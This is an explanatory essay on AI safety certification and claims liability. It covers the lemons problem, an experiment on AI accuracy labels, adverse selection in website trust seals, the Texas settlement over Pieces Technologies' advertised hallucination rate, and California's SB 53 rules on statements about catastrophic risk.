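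A company needs a state permit to run driverless cars on California's public roads, so a regulator can stop the service by suspending the permit. This happened to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023 another state regulator had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

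On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe for the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise had to stop its driverless service in the state immediately, while Waymo still had its permits and kept operating in the same city.

The suspension caused the shutdown in California. Two days later Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in other states, where the California permits had no legal force. The suspension, the accident and the bad publicity probably all contributed to that decision, and nobody can say whether Cruise would have stopped without the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, partly because of its cost.

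Cruise had a valid permit on the day of the accident, so the regulator's earlier approval did not prevent the harm. The permit was useful mainly because the regulator could revoke it. Anthropic's rating has no comparable legal effect, and a voluntary certificate usually has none unless a law or contract requires it.

### When buyers can't see quality

In 1970 George Akerlof used bad used cars, or "lemons", to explain what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do, and his account is now standard in economics. Suppose a careful maker can supply a medical chatbot for £100,000 and a careless one for £10,000. A hospital would pay £120,000 for the careful maker's chatbot and £20,000 for the other, but can't tell them apart. If half the chatbots on sale are good, the hospital will pay at most the average of £70,000. The careful maker can't cover its costs at that price, so it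 leaves the market and only bad chatbots remain on sale.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose in such a market. The 330 participants, recruited online, made 30 decisions each. They judged whether skin marks were cancerous, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for every correct answer.

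Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label of roughly 65% or 90%. All the good systems and a third of the lemons had the higher label. These lemons represented products that do well in tests but fail in use because their makers trained them on poor data. Another 30 people, whose market had nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's data, so they could identify the good one with certainty.

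A lower label always meant a lemon, but the value of a higher label depended on how many lemons there were. With six lemons, four good systems and two lemons had the higher label, so a system chosen at random from those six would be right with probability

4/6 × 90% + 2/6 × 15% = 65%

Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time without AI. On that assumption, the label made the AI worth using in this market, because a system chosen at random from all ten would be right only 45% of the time.

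| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a random system is right | Chance if it has the higher label | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (no clear effect) |

The labels helped people choose better systems, and the researchers can credit the labels for this because they assigned people to groups at random. The labels had no clear effect on how often people used AI. When three of the systems were lemons, people who saw labels delegated more decisions to AI on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish a substantial effect from none.

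People with complete information used AI more than those who saw only names. But they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Seeing nine bad systems beside the good one may also have put them off, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no group with full information and fewer bad systems.

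A hospital might sign a contract for several years, whereas participants in the experiment could change systems after every answer. The researchers also fixed the price and simulated the sellers, so good systems could not leave the market in the way Akerlof predicted. They did not compare the accuracy label with a pass-or-fail certificate. The experiment does show that even an unreliable accuracy label can help buyers avoid the worst products, provided there aren't too many bad ones.

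### Why bad sellers buy seals

A certificate could solve the lemons problem if only good sellers had one. But a seller with a poor reputation may have more to gain from a certificate than one that buyers already trust. If the certifier doesn't check carefully, the result will be adverse selection, in which the certificate attracts the sellers it was meant to exclude.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) measured adverse selection among popular websites by comparing the membership lists of two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with test results from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites automatically, gave a different email address to each site that asked for one, and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

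| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the TRUSTe seal. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the condition for a seal to be good news:

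P(seal if trustworthy) > P(seal if untrustworthy)

TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so its seal did not meet the condition. This could have been because complicated sites were more likely both to buy seals and to fail automatic tests, so Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did worse.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also disputed some of Edelman's examples, saying that one site had appeared on its membership list by mistake and had never held a certificate, and that two others were no longer in the programme. But more than half of the 50 bad sites would have to be mistakes for TRUSTe's members to look as good as other sites. Edelman disclosed in the paper that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

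As TRUSTe certified more sites, the share that were untrustworthy by Edelman's later measure rose from none of 28 sites in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit because users were slow to notice the change. The study judged all the earlier lists by recent test results, so it can't show whether an individual site had behaved better in the past.

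None of this proves that the seals changed what people bought, but there is some evidence that they did. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison websites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers, and notes that hundreds of firms kept renewing their seals. Firms can test a seal by showing it to only some visitors, so those that renewed probably had some reason to keep paying.

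### When certification works

BBBOnLine did better than TRUSTe, and price doesn't explain the difference, since BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year and TRUSTe up to $7,999. BBBOnLine required applicants to join a local business association and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

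A high fee alone doesn't stop careless makers from buying a safety seal. Suppose a seal would bring a careful chatbot maker £30,000 in extra sales and a careless one £50,000, because hospitals already trust the careful maker. If every applicant passes, both makers will buy the seal at £10,000, but only the careless one will buy it at £40,000.

Now suppose that the fee is £10,000 again, applicants pay it even if they fail, and a strict check passes 90% of careful makers but only 10% of careless ones. The expected gains before the fee are

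careful: 0.9 × £30,000 = £27,000

careless: 0.1 × £50,000 = £5,000

A costly certificate distinguishes careful sellers from careless ones when it costs careless sellers more, or when they are much less likely to pass. Only careful sellers then have a reason to apply.

Strict certification also has drawbacks. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy seal to new ones. The evidence that its checks worked is also weaker than it appears. Only 3 of 287 member sites were bad, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of bad sites among members runs from about 0.2% to 3%, which includes the 2.5% rate for other sites. When Edelman compared only complicated sites, BBBOnLine's members looked somewhat worse than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

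A guarantee can separate good sellers from bad ones without a certifier. Suppose a chatbot maker promises to pay £1,000 for every dangerous answer to a hospital whose patients receive a million answers a year. A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 answers would cost its maker £10,000 a year, while one that fails once in 1,000 would cost £1 million. If the hospital detects the failures, the careless maker couldn't afford to make the same promise. The seals offered no such guarantee, since TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care.

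### The Pieces settlement

The Texas case mentioned earlier concerned an error rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

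In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that this figure and others were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four large hospitals in the state were using the software. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement didn't include a fine.

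Pieces had to change how it advertises under its settlement with Texas. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, it must clearly define any metric it advertises. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures, which is close to having them certified.

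Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its rate was accurate. No court examined the evidence, so the settlement doesn't establish who was right. But proving a rate this low takes a lot of checking. If the rate applies to whole summaries, the rule of three requires 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error. At five minutes each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one doctor. Even if the claim was true, 5.4 million summaries could have included up to 54 severe errors.

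Texas was able to bring its case because Pieces had claimed a specific hallucination rate, "less than 1 per 100,000". Pieces describes the rate as the settlement's "sole focus", so Texas did not have to build the case around an injured patient. American courts often dismiss vague praise such as "the best care" as puffery, a boast that no reasonable buyer would treat as fact. A company can't easily use that defense for a specific number.

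### California's rule on catastrophic risk

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has prohibited frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. To count as catastrophic, a risk must, among other criteria, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

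The rule exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating for weapons from "very low" to "low" after it discovered that some of its filters had been off. The exemption would probably protect the earlier rating if Anthropic's staff had honestly and reasonably believed that the filters were running. If the company had discovered the lapse and hidden it, that would have been much harder to defend.

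Even without the exception, an attorney general would find a verbal rating difficult to challenge. Suppose a developer's own experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the company publishes "very low". The company could argue that it considers 5% very low for such a new technology. If it had published "below 0.1%", the experts' estimates would contradict that figure. In either case, the absence of a catastrophe wouldn't show whether the statement was misleading, so the best evidence would usually be inside the company.

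*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check what they say. It lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California still has to make. This choice affects liability because the law penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to test every model for 30 days than a promise to do "appropriate testing". If California doesn't require detail, the law could encourage developers to promise less.

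There is no good evidence that this has happened. Anthropic made its policy more flexible in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but the company gave other reasons. The timing alone doesn't show that fear of liability played a part.

### Are precise claims riskier?

A vague claim could also lead to a lawsuit, for example if the maker of the medical chatbot advertises it as "safe for children" and the chatbot tells a parent to give a toddler an adult dose.

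A state that sued over the advertisement would have to persuade a court that "safe" meant something definite enough to be false. The nature of the harm might make this easier, because a parent could reasonably take "safe for children" to mean that the chatbot won't recommend an overdose. But it would be hard to tell how much the wording had contributed to the suit, because the state might have sued over such a serious harm whatever the maker had said, perhaps by arguing that the product was defective.

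The Pieces case suggests that precise claims are easier to challenge, but not that they lead to heavier punishment, since the company paid no fine. One settlement also can't show how companies with vaguer claims fare. A better test would compare many companies with similar failure rates, some that published numbers and some that said only "safe", and count how often each group was sued and how much it paid.

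Companies may make vaguer claims even without such evidence. A cautious lawyer could advise the maker of the medical chatbot to replace "fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 10,000" with "designed with your safety in mind". The new wording would be harder to disprove, but hospitals would lose a figure that might have helped them avoid a bad product. Regulators can reduce the incentive to be vague by protecting honest estimates, as SB 53's good-faith exception does, and by requiring evidence for the word "safe" as well as for numbers.

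The maker can also protect itself by making its claim more precise. "Below 0.1%" sounds like a promise about every future answer, and a software update could make it false. "In March, version 2.3 gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 patients' questions" describes a completed test, so it stays true even if version 2.4 gives dangerous answers. The maker could still mislead hospitals by continuing to use the March figure to sell a later version that it knew to be worse.
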